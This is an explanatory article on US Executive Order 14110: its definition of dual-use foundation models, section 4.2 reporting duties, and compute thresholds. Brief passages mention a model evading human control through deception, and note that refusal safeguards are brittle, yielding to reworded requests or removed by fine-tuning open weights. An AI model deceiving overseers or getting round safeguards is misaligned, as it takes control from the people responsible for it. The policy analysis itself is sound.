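# Executive Order 14110's definition of dual-use foundation models and the reports it required from AI developers

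## The 2023 order and the ideas needed to read it

Executive Order 14110 was a directive on artificial intelligence (AI) that US President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages and covers subjects from civil rights to the hiring of AI specialists. One short part, section 4.2, required private companies building the most capable AI systems to report to the government. They had to disclose what they were training or planned to train, who held the finished model and how they guarded it, and how it had performed in safety tests. The order created a new legal category for these systems, the "dual-use foundation model". President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial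 Intelligence* (2026), an explainer from the Congressional Research Service.

### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written instruction from the President, usually to executive branch agencies. The Constitution does not mention such orders and no statute gives a general power to issue them, but nobody seriously doubts that the President can do so. The main limit is that an order has legal force only where the President draws on a power that the Constitution or an act of Congress already grants, as Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a guide for members of Congress.

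The leading case arose in 1952, during the Korean War, when President Harry Truman directed his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep them running through a strike. The steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court held the seizure unconstitutional because neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorised it. Courts still classify such disputes using the scheme in Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. A President's authority is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, and weakest when the President acts against Congress's will.

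Biden therefore could not impose a reporting duty on private companies without existing legal authority. Section 4.2 directs the Secretary of Commerce to "require" the reports using authority from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on industrial supply for national defence. Richards also cites the act as an example of Congress delegating power to the President, but refers to a different part of it, the power to prioritise defence contracts. Whether the act also covers safety tests on AI models is contested.

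Executive orders are also easy to undo. An order stays in force after the President who signed it leaves office, but a successor can revoke it immediately, for any reason, with a new order. Richards gives the example of a rule on notices telling workers that they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush imposed it in 1992, Bill Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. Congress can stop this cycle by writing an order's content into a statute, but it did not do so for Executive Order 14110.

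### The agencies inside the Commerce Department

Section 4.2 names only the Secretary of Commerce. The Commerce Department assigned the collection of reports to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls on commercial goods with military uses. BIS already had experience with compulsory questionnaires because it surveys defence suppliers under the Defense Production Act.

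Biden gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 270 days to write guidelines for testing the safety of AI models. NIST is a measurement laboratory that writes technical standards and is not a regulator. Companies were then to report the results of tests based on its guidelines.

On 1 November 2023, two days after the order, the department announced a US AI Safety Institute within NIST. The institute has since changed its name twice. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025), and NIST (2025) confirmed that it would stay within NIST. By October 2026, it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*,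 2026). The second change follows the federal government's adoption of "super intelligence" as its term for AI, which Terrill describes in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026). Publications from between the two changes use the name CAISI.

Companies take part in the centre's present work voluntarily. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists agreements with developers and unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The centre is still part of the Commerce Department, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials cited in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

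### Foundation models, weights and tests

An AI model is the part of an AI system that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A foundation model is trained on a large and varied body of data so that people can use or adapt it for many tasks. Researchers at Stanford University coined the term in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, can for example write software, summarise contracts and translate Portuguese, whereas an older translation program could only translate.

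Training gives a model its abilities. A language model starts with random internal settings and processes an enormous amount of text, computing at each point how likely every possible next word is. After each batch of text, the training software adjusts the settings slightly to make the words that actually came next more likely. After "The capital of France is", for instance, the adjustment makes "Paris" more likely. Developers usually follow this long first stage with shorter ones, called fine-tuning, in which they train the model to answer helpfully and refuse dangerous requests.

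Those settings are the model weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion of them. At two bytes each, they take up about 350 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies the files and has suitable computers can run the model without its developer. The order therefore dealt separately with who possessed the weights and how companies protected them.

In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download. The Chinese company Z.ai did this with GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and NIST records that the American centre then assessed the model. A developer cannot take back an open-weight release, and anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further to remove its refusals. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's weights, so it could still change the model or cut off a user.

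Training computation is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For language models, researchers estimate it by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run, and then by six. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, so:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10^23 operations

The order's general reporting threshold was 10^26 operations, more than 300 times as many. This is a total, whereas a computing cluster's speed is measured in operations per second. The order used total operations for models and operations per second for the clusters that train them.

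Red-teaming is structured testing in which people act as adversaries and try to make an AI system misbehave. The order's definition includes testing for harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, and ways of misusing the system. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI brought in more than fifty outside experts, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, to try to get dangerous answers from it.

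### "Dual-use" in export control and in the order

The term "dual-use" is much older than AI regulation. In export control, it describes goods with both civilian and military applications. The Congressional Research Service gives sensors, lasers and avionics (aircraft electronics) as examples. These fall under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement through which some forty states coordinate their export controls. A thermal camera is dual-use because soldiers as well as firefighters can use it, so the seller usually needs a licence to ship it to certain countries.

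Biden's order kept the term "dual-use" but changed the test for it. Under section 3(k), a model qualified if, among other things, it performed very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Military usefulness was not itself a criterion. An export lawyer might well call a model dual-use if it could plan supply routes for both an army and a parcel company, but the order would not cover it unless its abilities also created a serious risk of that kind. The order would cover a large general model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, even if no army had any interest in it.

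One of the order's examples, a model that can evade human control through deception, is even further from the older meaning. Such a model could be dangerous even if no buyer or user had bad intentions. "Dual-use" in the order is therefore closer to "dangerously capable" than to "civilian and military", which can easily mislead readers who know the term from export law. The older sense is also still in use. Writing in 2026 about a later order on AI models with strong cyber abilities, the Congressional Research Service explained these models by comparing them with lasers and avionics.

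### The voluntary commitments of July 2023

Before the order, the White House relied on voluntary commitments from AI companies. On 21 July 2023 it convened seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and announced the first commitments. The announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), also disclosed that an executive order was in preparation. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability made commitments on 12 September. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a "bridge to government action".

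The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. The companies promised to:

1. red-team their models, using both their own staff and outsiders;
2. work towards sharing information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal employees;
4. reward outsiders who find flaws;
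5. develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated images and sound;
6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
7. research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Commitments that concerned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any released at the time, such as GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The text contains no penalty for breaking the commitments.

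Section 4.2 required companies to report on the first and third of these promises, red-teaming and the protection of weights, but did not require them to do either. They had to give the government their test results and describe how they protected their weights. The section set no pass mark for the tests and no minimum standard of security. Until NIST finished its guidelines, companies had to report only the results of any tests they had carried out.

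The order's wording on tests draws directly on the July text. That text lists biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber abilities, the use of tools and control of physical systems, self-replication, and societal risks such as discrimination. The order's interim list covers biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication or propagation. It omits discrimination and chemical and radiological weapons, although both kinds of weapon appear in the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model.

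The reporting duty included little of the other commitments. It covered part of the second promise by requiring companies to give information to the government, but under the July text companies were also to share information with each other and work with universities and civil society. The reports went to officials, so they did not replace the public reports that companies had promised. Section 4.2 did not cover rewards for finding flaws, the labelling of AI-generated content or research on societal risks.

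The order also required things that no company had offered in July. Developers had to report training that was under way or planned, so officials could learn of a model before it existed. They also had to state who owned and who possessed the weights. Anyone with a large enough computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The developers' duty applied to any company developing a potential dual-use foundation model, or showing an intent to develop one, whether or not it was willing to sign a commitment.

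### Timeline

- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110 and gives the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports.
- 26 January 2024: BIS sends a mandatory survey to the developers it has identified, two days before that deadline.
- 11 September 2024: BIS proposes a rule that would put reporting on a regular quarterly footing.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes the order, with the proposed rule still unfinished.

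## The definition, clause by clause

The reporting duty in section 4.2 applied to companies developing potential dual-use foundation models, so its reach depended on what that term meant. Section 3(k) of the order, as the Federal Register prints it, consists of one long sentence with five requirements and a short one about safeguards. To fall within the category, an AI model has to meet all five:

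1. its training data are broad;
2. it generally uses self-supervision, a way of training without human labels;
3. it has at least tens of billions of parameters (another word for model weights);
4. people can apply it in a wide range of contexts;
5. it performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health and safety, or someone could easily modify it so that it did.

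The order joins the five requirements with semicolons and a final "and", so a model must meet all of them. BIS kept this structure in the rule it proposed in the Federal Register (2024), which lists the requirements as items (A) to (E). The definition therefore excludes dangerous models that are too small and huge models that can do nothing dangerous.

The requirements concern the model, not the AI system around it. A company that adds a filter to its chatbot to block certain questions changes the system but not the model.

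### Broad data and self-supervision

The order does not define "broad data" or give any measure of breadth, such as a number of subjects or sources. The term clearly covers text from across the web and excludes a collection of chess games, but it is harder to tell whether it covers a large collection from one field, such as every published paper in biology. Miranda Bogen, in a set of commentaries on AI definitions by Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, expects disputes over the similar phrase "broad data set" in a 2025 California law.

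The broad-data requirement leaves out some dangerous models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find. It produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The paper excludes such narrow models from its proposed category of "frontier AI" on the grounds that their makers intend the harm or can at least foresee it, so more targeted rules suit them better. The order also excludes these models by requiring broad data, but it gives no reason for the requirement.

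In self-supervised training, the right answers come from the data itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021) gives the example of hiding a word in "I like ___ sprouts" and training the model to fill it in. Predicting the next word of a text works the same way. Older image classifiers, by contrast, needed people to label their training photographs one by one, and the cost of that work limited how much data a developer could use.

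The word "generally" is ambiguous. It may mean only that such models are usually trained this way, in which case the second requirement excludes nothing. Or it may mean that a particular model must have used self-supervision for most of its training. The Stanford definition that the order adapts supports the first reading, because it puts the phrase in parentheses. The proposed rule supports the second, because it lists the phrase as a separate lettered condition. Under either reading, a chatbot trained mainly by self-supervision stays in the category even if its developer adds a shorter stage of training on human ratings. Only the second reading would exclude a model trained mainly on labelled data.

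### Size and breadth of use

"At least tens of billions" of parameters is not an exact figure. Read literally, the plural might mean 20 billion. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, took it to mean 10 billion in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a study of open-weight models that the order had commissioned. NTIA treated anything smaller as outside the definition but acknowledged that many highly capable open-weight models are below that size.

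The order counts the parameters that a model "contains", which matters for models that use only some of them at a time. Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI, has about 47 billion parameters but uses about 13 billion to process each token. NTIA calls it a dual-use foundation model.

That label is harder to justify under the fifth requirement. NTIA concluded in the same study that no model then available gave people more help with weapons than they could find on the internet. Mixtral would therefore have had to qualify through its cyber abilities, a capacity for deception or some risk that the order does not list. NTIA was probably using the term loosely. It treated "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms, while noting that not every foundation model has dual-use abilities.

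The size requirement also excludes many models that researchers would call foundation models. In their definition, Bommasani and colleagues named BERT (a Google language model), CLIP (an OpenAI model that matches images with captions), and GPT-3 as examples. BERT and CLIP each have fewer than a billion parameters, and only GPT-3 is large enough to meet the order's requirement.

The fourth requirement, a wide range of contexts, concerns what people can do with the model, whereas the first concerns the data it was trained on. The two usually go together, but a speech transcription model may have learned from recordings on many subjects and still only transcribe speech. The order does not specify whether being useful for many tasks within a single field is enough. A model that helped with dozens of different jobs in a biology laboratory could meet the requirement or fail it, depending on whether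 each job counts as a separate context.

### Dangerous performance

Most large chatbots meet the first four requirements. Three days after the order, a comment from the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) equated dual-use foundation models with highly capable general-purpose models such as GPT-4. The fifth requirement makes the category narrower than that, at least as written.

The definition's list of protected interests comes from a law that Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection* defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that their loss would have "a debilitating impact" on security, national economic security, or national public health or safety. Section 3(k) repeats the list, including its closing words, "or any combination of those matters". The order replaces "debilitating impact" with "serious risk", which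 is a lower standard because a risk may never materialise.

The order does not specify how likely or how large a harm must be for the risk to count as serious. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines, defines risk as a combination of the probability of a harm and its size. By that definition, a very small chance of a pandemic could be as serious as a probable attack on one company. The draft also notes that the risk of misuse depends on attackers' motives and resources and on society's defences, and that many attacks require physical equipment. Section 3(k) mentions none of these factors. As worded, it attributes the risk to the tasks, so a model could qualify by being very good at a dangerous task even if few people were able or willing to use it for that purpose.

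The order sets no standard of comparison for "high levels of performance." Almost any large chatbot knows more chemistry than the average person, but far fewer could match a weapons chemist. Another possible standard is what someone could already do with a search engine, which NTIA used to assess the danger from weapons. The Safety Institute's draft similarly covered only the additional risk from a model.

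The word "easily" leaves open how much money, time and skill a modification may take. A model with 50 billion parameters that is mediocre at hacking would almost certainly qualify if two days of extra training on public examples of attack code would make it excellent. If the same improvement took a year and a secret collection of data, the model probably would not qualify. NTIA observed that customising an existing model typically takes much less knowledge and computing power than training a new one, but this comparison does not establish how much effort is too much to count as "easily".

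The order also does not specify who must be able to modify the model easily. If the test is what an outsider could do, a model might first meet the definition when its developer published the weights, but publication makes no difference if the test is what the developer could do. The developer test fits the reporting duty better, since companies had to report models still in training, when no outsider had access to them.

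### The three examples

The order gives three examples of dangerous performance. The first is a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model could do this by explaining a known method well enough for a beginner to follow, or by helping someone buy the ingredients. This example has two likely sources, both from July 2023. The voluntary commitments published by the White House referred to lowering "barriers to entry" for weapons, but did not mention nuclear weapons or non-experts. Anderljung and colleagues wrote about a non-expert designing and synthesising new biological or chemical weapons.

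The second example is a model that enables powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (software flaws that let an attacker in) across a wide range of targets. A model that only wrote convincing fraudulent emails would not match it, because such emails exploit people rather than flaws in code. The same ability can also help defenders find flaws to repair. The July commitments acknowledged this and accepted that companies might reasonably include such capabilities in their systems. Section 3(k) has no exception for defensive use, but the order elsewhere told the Defense and Homeland Security departments to try out AI for finding flaws in government software, so meeting the definition did not mean that the government wanted companies to avoid building a model.

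The third example is evading human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation". Obfuscation means making something hard to understand, as when a program hides what its code does. The order does not specify whether the model itself evades control or helps a person do so. The closest earlier text is again from Anderljung and colleagues, whose list includes evading human control by almost the same means. They were concerned that future systems might develop both the ability and the tendency to deceive their users, which favours the first reading.

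The list of examples is open because "such as" introduces it, and a model needs to match only one example because "or" joins them. A model that could disrupt payment systems and start a banking crisis would endanger national economic security, although none of the examples concerns the economy. The Safety Institute read the definition broadly. Its draft, which describes its scope as consistent with section 3(k), covers models that generate sexual abuse images of children or intimate images of real people without their consent, neither of which resembles the three examples. A company could have objected that courts often interpret general words in light of the examples beside them, so an unlisted danger should be comparably serious.

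Anderljung and colleagues gave a fourth example, highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, which section 3(k) does not include. The order addresses disinformation and discrimination elsewhere. In the collection by Lenhart and colleagues, Ranjit Singh reports that civil rights and labour groups criticised the decision to base the order's most concrete category of model on national security alone.

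### Models with safeguards

The last sentence of section 3(k) keeps a model in the category even if its provider adds technical safeguards meant to stop users from exploiting the model's unsafe capabilities. Such safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and filtering its answers. Singh describes the definition as a move from regulating what AI does to regulating what it can do.

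One reason for such a sentence is that safeguards fail. In its draft, the Safety Institute calls them "brittle" and notes that models trained to decline harmful requests often comply when someone rewords the request. Users of an open-weight model can remove the refusals entirely with further training. Someone who stole a private model's weights could do the same, and would also avoid any filter running on the developer's computers.

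The sentence also prevents developers from using their safeguards to avoid reporting on them. Companies had to report the measures they had taken to make their models safe. If those measures had taken a model out of the category, a developer could have added refusals, decided for itself that its model no longer qualified, and told the government nothing about whether the refusals worked.

The sentence does not cover every safety measure, though. A developer might remove dangerous biology from the training data, leaving the model without the capability, whereas a model that refuses dangerous requests still has it. Whether the filtered model meets the fifth requirement then depends on whether someone could easily teach it what the developer left out.

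### Five hypothetical models

The table applies the requirements to five imaginary models. The chatbot and the open-weight model contain enough knowledge to guide a beginner through making a chemical weapon. The hacking model can find and exploit flaws in widely used software without help, and the protein model can design new toxins.

| Model | Broad data | Self-supervision | Size | Many contexts | Dangerous performance | In the category? |
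|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot with strong refusals, 400 billion parameters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, despite the refusals | Yes |
| Model fine-tuned for hacking, 8 billion parameters | Yes, in its original training | Yes | No | Probably | Yes | No |
| Protein-sequence model, 100 billion parameters | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Unclear |
| Image generator, 20 billion parameters | Yes | Probably | Yes | Probably | Doubtful | Probably not |
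| Open-weight model with its safeguards removed, 70 billion parameters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The hacking model closely matches the order's second example and falls outside the definition only because it is too small. Removing the safeguards from the open-weight model doesn't change its status, because the original already met the definition. Removing safeguards from a model with no dangerous knowledge wouldn't make it meet the definition either, since this only exposes abilities the model already has.

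The protein model is the hardest case. Biologists write proteins as strings of letters, one for each amino acid, so a developer can hide some letters and train a model to restore them, as with missing words in text. The training data may cover proteins from every branch of life, but they are all one kind of data, and the model's uses all lie in biology. The best argument for counting it as a dual-use foundation model is that section 4.2(b) set a separate, lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which would have been pointless if no such model could meet the definition. But section 4.2(b) applies to "any model" above the threshold, so the drafters may have meant to extend the reporting duty to models that section 3(k) did not cover. NTIA found in 2024 that biological design tools with more than 10 billion parameters were only beginning to appear.

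Developers commonly train image generators by adding random noise to pictures and teaching the model to recover the originals. The original pictures serve as the correct answers, so the training is at least close to self-supervision. One model can also have varied uses, such as illustrating a children's book or drafting an advertisement. The July commitments explicitly covered image generators, with OpenAI's DALL-E 2 as the benchmark, but Section 3(k) does not mention them, and none of its three examples of danger involves pictures. An image generator would have to qualify by posing a danger the section does not list, such as producing the abusive images included in the Safety Institute's draft.

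These results concern only the definition. The duty to report depended in the first instance on technical conditions, chiefly the 10^26 threshold.

### Where the wording came from

The first two requirements come almost directly from Stanford, where Bommasani and colleagues defined a foundation model as one trained on broad data, "generally using self-supervision at scale", that people can adapt to a wide range of later tasks. They rejected the name "general-purpose model" because they thought it missed that these models are unfinished and serve as a common base for more specialised ones. They also rejected "language model" as too narrow, because the same methods worked on images and other data. The order replaced "at scale" with a minimum number of parameters. It also replaced adaptability with applicability, which suits a chatbot that people use without adapting it.

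Stanford's definition contains nothing about danger. Anderljung and colleagues added that element when they defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could have dangerous capabilities severe enough to threaten public safety. They chose "could" because developers may not know what a model can do until late in its development, and many precautions have to be taken earlier. In section 3(k), "could" refers instead to later modification. The order addresses uncertainty about capabilities in section 4.2, which places the reporting duty on companies developing *potential* dual-use foundation models. Anderljung and colleagues also warned that their definition was not precise enough for regulation. The order adopted much of the same language and relied on its technical conditions for precision.

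The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, instead regulates the "general-purpose AI model", one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition mentions self-supervision only as an example. It sets no minimum size, does not require a model to be dangerous, and excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market, whereas the order covered even models that a company was still only planning. The EU and American definitions more likely both derive from the Stanford definition. Lenhart and colleagues present the EU definition as the source of the American one, but EU lawmakers settled the final EU text after Biden had signed the order.

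In practice, the EU's definition covers much smaller models than the order's did. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model is general-purpose, as a rule of thumb, if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers typically use about that much computation to train a model with one billion parameters, a tenth of the minimum size that NTIA read into the order. The Act places additional duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", whereas section 3(k) covered only models that were both general and dangerous.

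## How computing power decided who had to report

A company planning a model could estimate how much computation the training would take, but it could not yet test the model for the dangerous abilities in section 3(k). Section 4.2(b) of the order therefore made estimated computation the practical test. It required the Secretary of Commerce to define "technical conditions" for models and computing clusters, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly.

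Until the Secretary did so, interim conditions applied. As the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) prints them, they covered:

- any model whose training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations;
- any model whose training used mainly biological sequence data and more than 10^23 such operations;
- any cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 such operations per second for training AI, if its machines stood in a single data centre and had network links of over 100 gigabits per second.

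Integer operations use whole numbers, and floating-point operations use numbers in a form of scientific notation. Because the order counted both, a developer could not stay under the threshold by switching from one to the other. The order also gave every operation equal weight, although 8-bit calculations take much less time and energy than 32-bit ones.

### Models that did not exist yet

The order required reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop potential dual-use foundation models". The word "potential" meant a company had to report before anyone had established that its model was dangerous. The phrase "demonstrating an intent to develop" extended the requirement to companies that had not begun training.

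The order does not define intent. A company that had bought the chips and set a start date had surely shown intent, but it is less clear whether an executive's remark about building a bigger model some day would count. The proposed rule of September 2024 would have settled most such cases by covering only activities planned for the next six months.

The interim conditions fit awkwardly with this duty to report plans, because they refer to a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. BIS nevertheless treated plans as reportable. According to its Federal Register notice, BIS sent the 2024 survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models.

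### Estimating a model's training computation

The usual formula for estimating the number of operations used in training is 6 × parameters × training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The computer uses two to multiply the parameter by another number and add the result to a running total, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

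The proposed rule followed the same convention, counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations even though chips often perform both in a single step. A company that counted that step as one operation would have halved its total.

Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10^25

That is a little over a third of the general threshold. The example is close to a real model, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, whose training computation Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, estimates at 3.8 × 10^25 operations. With 400 billion parameters, a developer would need about 42 trillion tokens to cross the threshold:

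10^26 ÷ (6 × 400 billion) ≈ 41.7 trillion

Section 3(k) counts all of a model's parameters, but the calculation of training operations counts only those used for each token. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) puts its training at about 3 × 10^24 operations and treats it as a credible frontier-level model.

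| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3% |
| Hypothetical smaller model | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6% |
| Hypothetical large model | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | 36% |
| Same model, more text | 400 billion | 42 trillion | 1.01 × 10^26 | 101% |

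The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower. A protein model with 100 billion parameters, all in use for each token, would cross it after training on about 167 billion tokens. The order required that a model use "primarily" biological data but did not say how much that meant. BIS left these models out of the proposed rule and planned a separate survey for them.

A developer can also calculate total operations from its hardware records by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a family of language models, gives an example in which 16 chips ran for 10,674 seconds, or about three hours. Each had a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second and achieved 30% of it, so together they performed 1.15 × 10^20 operations. Chips fall short of their peak largely because they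 spend time waiting for data.

### Which computation counted

The order applied its threshold to the model, whereas the proposed rule applied it to the "training run". The rule defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning. If a company used 8 × 10^25 operations on a model's first long stage of training and 3 × 10^25 on later stages, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would exceed the order's threshold. It would exceed the proposed rule's threshold only if BIS treated the stages as one run, and the rule's text does not make clear whether BIS would.

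The difference also matters for a company that fine-tunes someone else's model. If the original developer used 2 × 10^26 operations, the adapted model's total training would also exceed 10^26, so the order's wording arguably covered it. But if the second company's own run was small, the proposed rule would not require that company to give notice.

Neither text counted inference, the computation that a finished model uses to produce answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) says the order does not address it. Many newer models work through long intermediate steps before they answer, so a developer can get better answers from the same weights by using more computation at that stage. That extra computation would not count toward the 10^26 threshold.

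### The duty on owners of computing clusters

Section 4.2(a)(ii) created a separate duty for companies, individuals and other organisations that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster". They had to report the acquisition, development or possession, including the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. Owners had to report even if they never trained a model, so the duty could cover a cloud company that rented out all its machines. The section did not require owners to name their customers or explain what the machines were for.

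The network condition distinguished clusters that can train one large model from buildings that merely contain many chips. Machines that train a model together constantly exchange adjustments to its weights, so slow links leave them idle. A link of 100 gigabits per second could carry all of GPT-3's weights, about 350 gigabytes, in 28 seconds. The order required the machines to be "transitively connected", so two machines could count as connected through a third.

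A cluster at exactly the speed threshold would need about 11.6 days to perform 10^26 operations:

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

This is the minimum time, because it assumes that every chip runs at its theoretical maximum speed throughout. At 30% of that speed, as in the *Thomson* example, the same work would take about 39 days.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, based on a comparison in *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026* (2025). The threshold therefore corresponds to about 100,000 of these chips. An H100 runs roughly twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which some developers use in training, so about 50,000 might have been enough. Neither the order nor the proposed rule specified a number format, but the proposed rule excluded the higher speeds that chipmakers quote for "sparsity", a technique for skipping multiplications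 by zero.

BIS proposed two larger changes, raising the network condition from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the requirement that all the machines be in one data centre. An owner might, for example, have 60,000 H100s at each of two neighbouring sites. At the H100's 16-bit speed, neither site reaches 10^20 operations per second, so the order's interim conditions would cover neither. Together they reach 1.2 × 10^20, and the proposed rule would cover them as one cluster if the link between them was fast enough.

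The model and cluster conditions applied independently. A company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations by running a cluster below the reporting threshold for longer would report only the model. A company that used a cluster above the threshold to train hundreds of small models would report only the cluster.

Section 4.2(c) required the Commerce Department to propose rules for American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The interim test for these models required both more than 10^26 operations and a cluster that met the order's speed and network conditions. Section 4.2(a), by contrast, required companies to report on their own models and clusters.

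### Where the definition and the threshold came apart

BIS said it intended the proposed rule's reporting requirements for dual-use foundation models that met the technical conditions. But the clause that triggered the duty to report covered "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations, whether or not the model was dangerous. A company training a weather-forecasting model above that threshold would have had to notify BIS. BIS would then have asked follow-up questions about dual-use foundation models, and the company could presumably have replied that it had none.

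The order's interim conditions also applied to "any model" above the threshold. Officials could therefore ask about a model without first judging its abilities, and companies did not get to make that judgement themselves.

The threshold also excluded some dangerous models. Two of the five hypothetical models in the previous section, a chatbot with 400 billion parameters and an open-weight model with 70 billion, clearly met the definition. If their developers had trained each on 15 trillion tokens, neither would have met the technical conditions, even though both could guide a beginner through making a chemical weapon.

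A developer could also reach advanced capabilities without a training run of that size. *Beyond Training* reports four techniques that the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using unusually large amounts of computation for inference.

### How many models and companies crossed the threshold

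In September 2024, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all well-resourced technology companies. Citing a survey by Epoch AI, it added that "all or virtually all models in use" fell below the computation threshold. The survey listed 81 models above 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold.

The proposed rule would have applied to American citizens, permanent residents and organisations, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. Its definition of "company" included universities and other non-profit bodies. A Chinese developer working in China would not have had to report, however large its model.

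The first model known to have crossed the threshold was Grok-3, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Elon Musk's company xAI released it in February 2025, just after the order ended. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 4.6 × 10^26 operations. A cluster at the order's speed threshold would have needed 53 days at full speed to do that much work, so xAI almost certainly began training while the order was in force.

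In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed were trained with more than 10^25 operations. Only Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10^26, and the Claude Opus 4 estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 was speculative. Several others, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no numerical estimate.

These counts are uncertain because many developers do not publish their training compute totals. In Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the best-documented estimates may be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the most speculative by a factor of 30. Grok-3 would remain above the threshold even if its true figure were a third of the estimate. Claude Opus 4 might fall below it, since Epoch AI's notes give a probable range that starts at 5 × 10^25.

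Sources disagree about how many models exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, reported in October that outside analysts placed a few models above it, including recent ones from OpenAI as well as xAI. A Brookings explainer on California's AI safety law, which uses the same threshold, describes it as several orders of magnitude above current models. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-4, released in 2023, used about a fifth of that amount. Brookings also estimates that the California law covers roughly five to eight companies, but that law has a revenue test that the federal order lacked.

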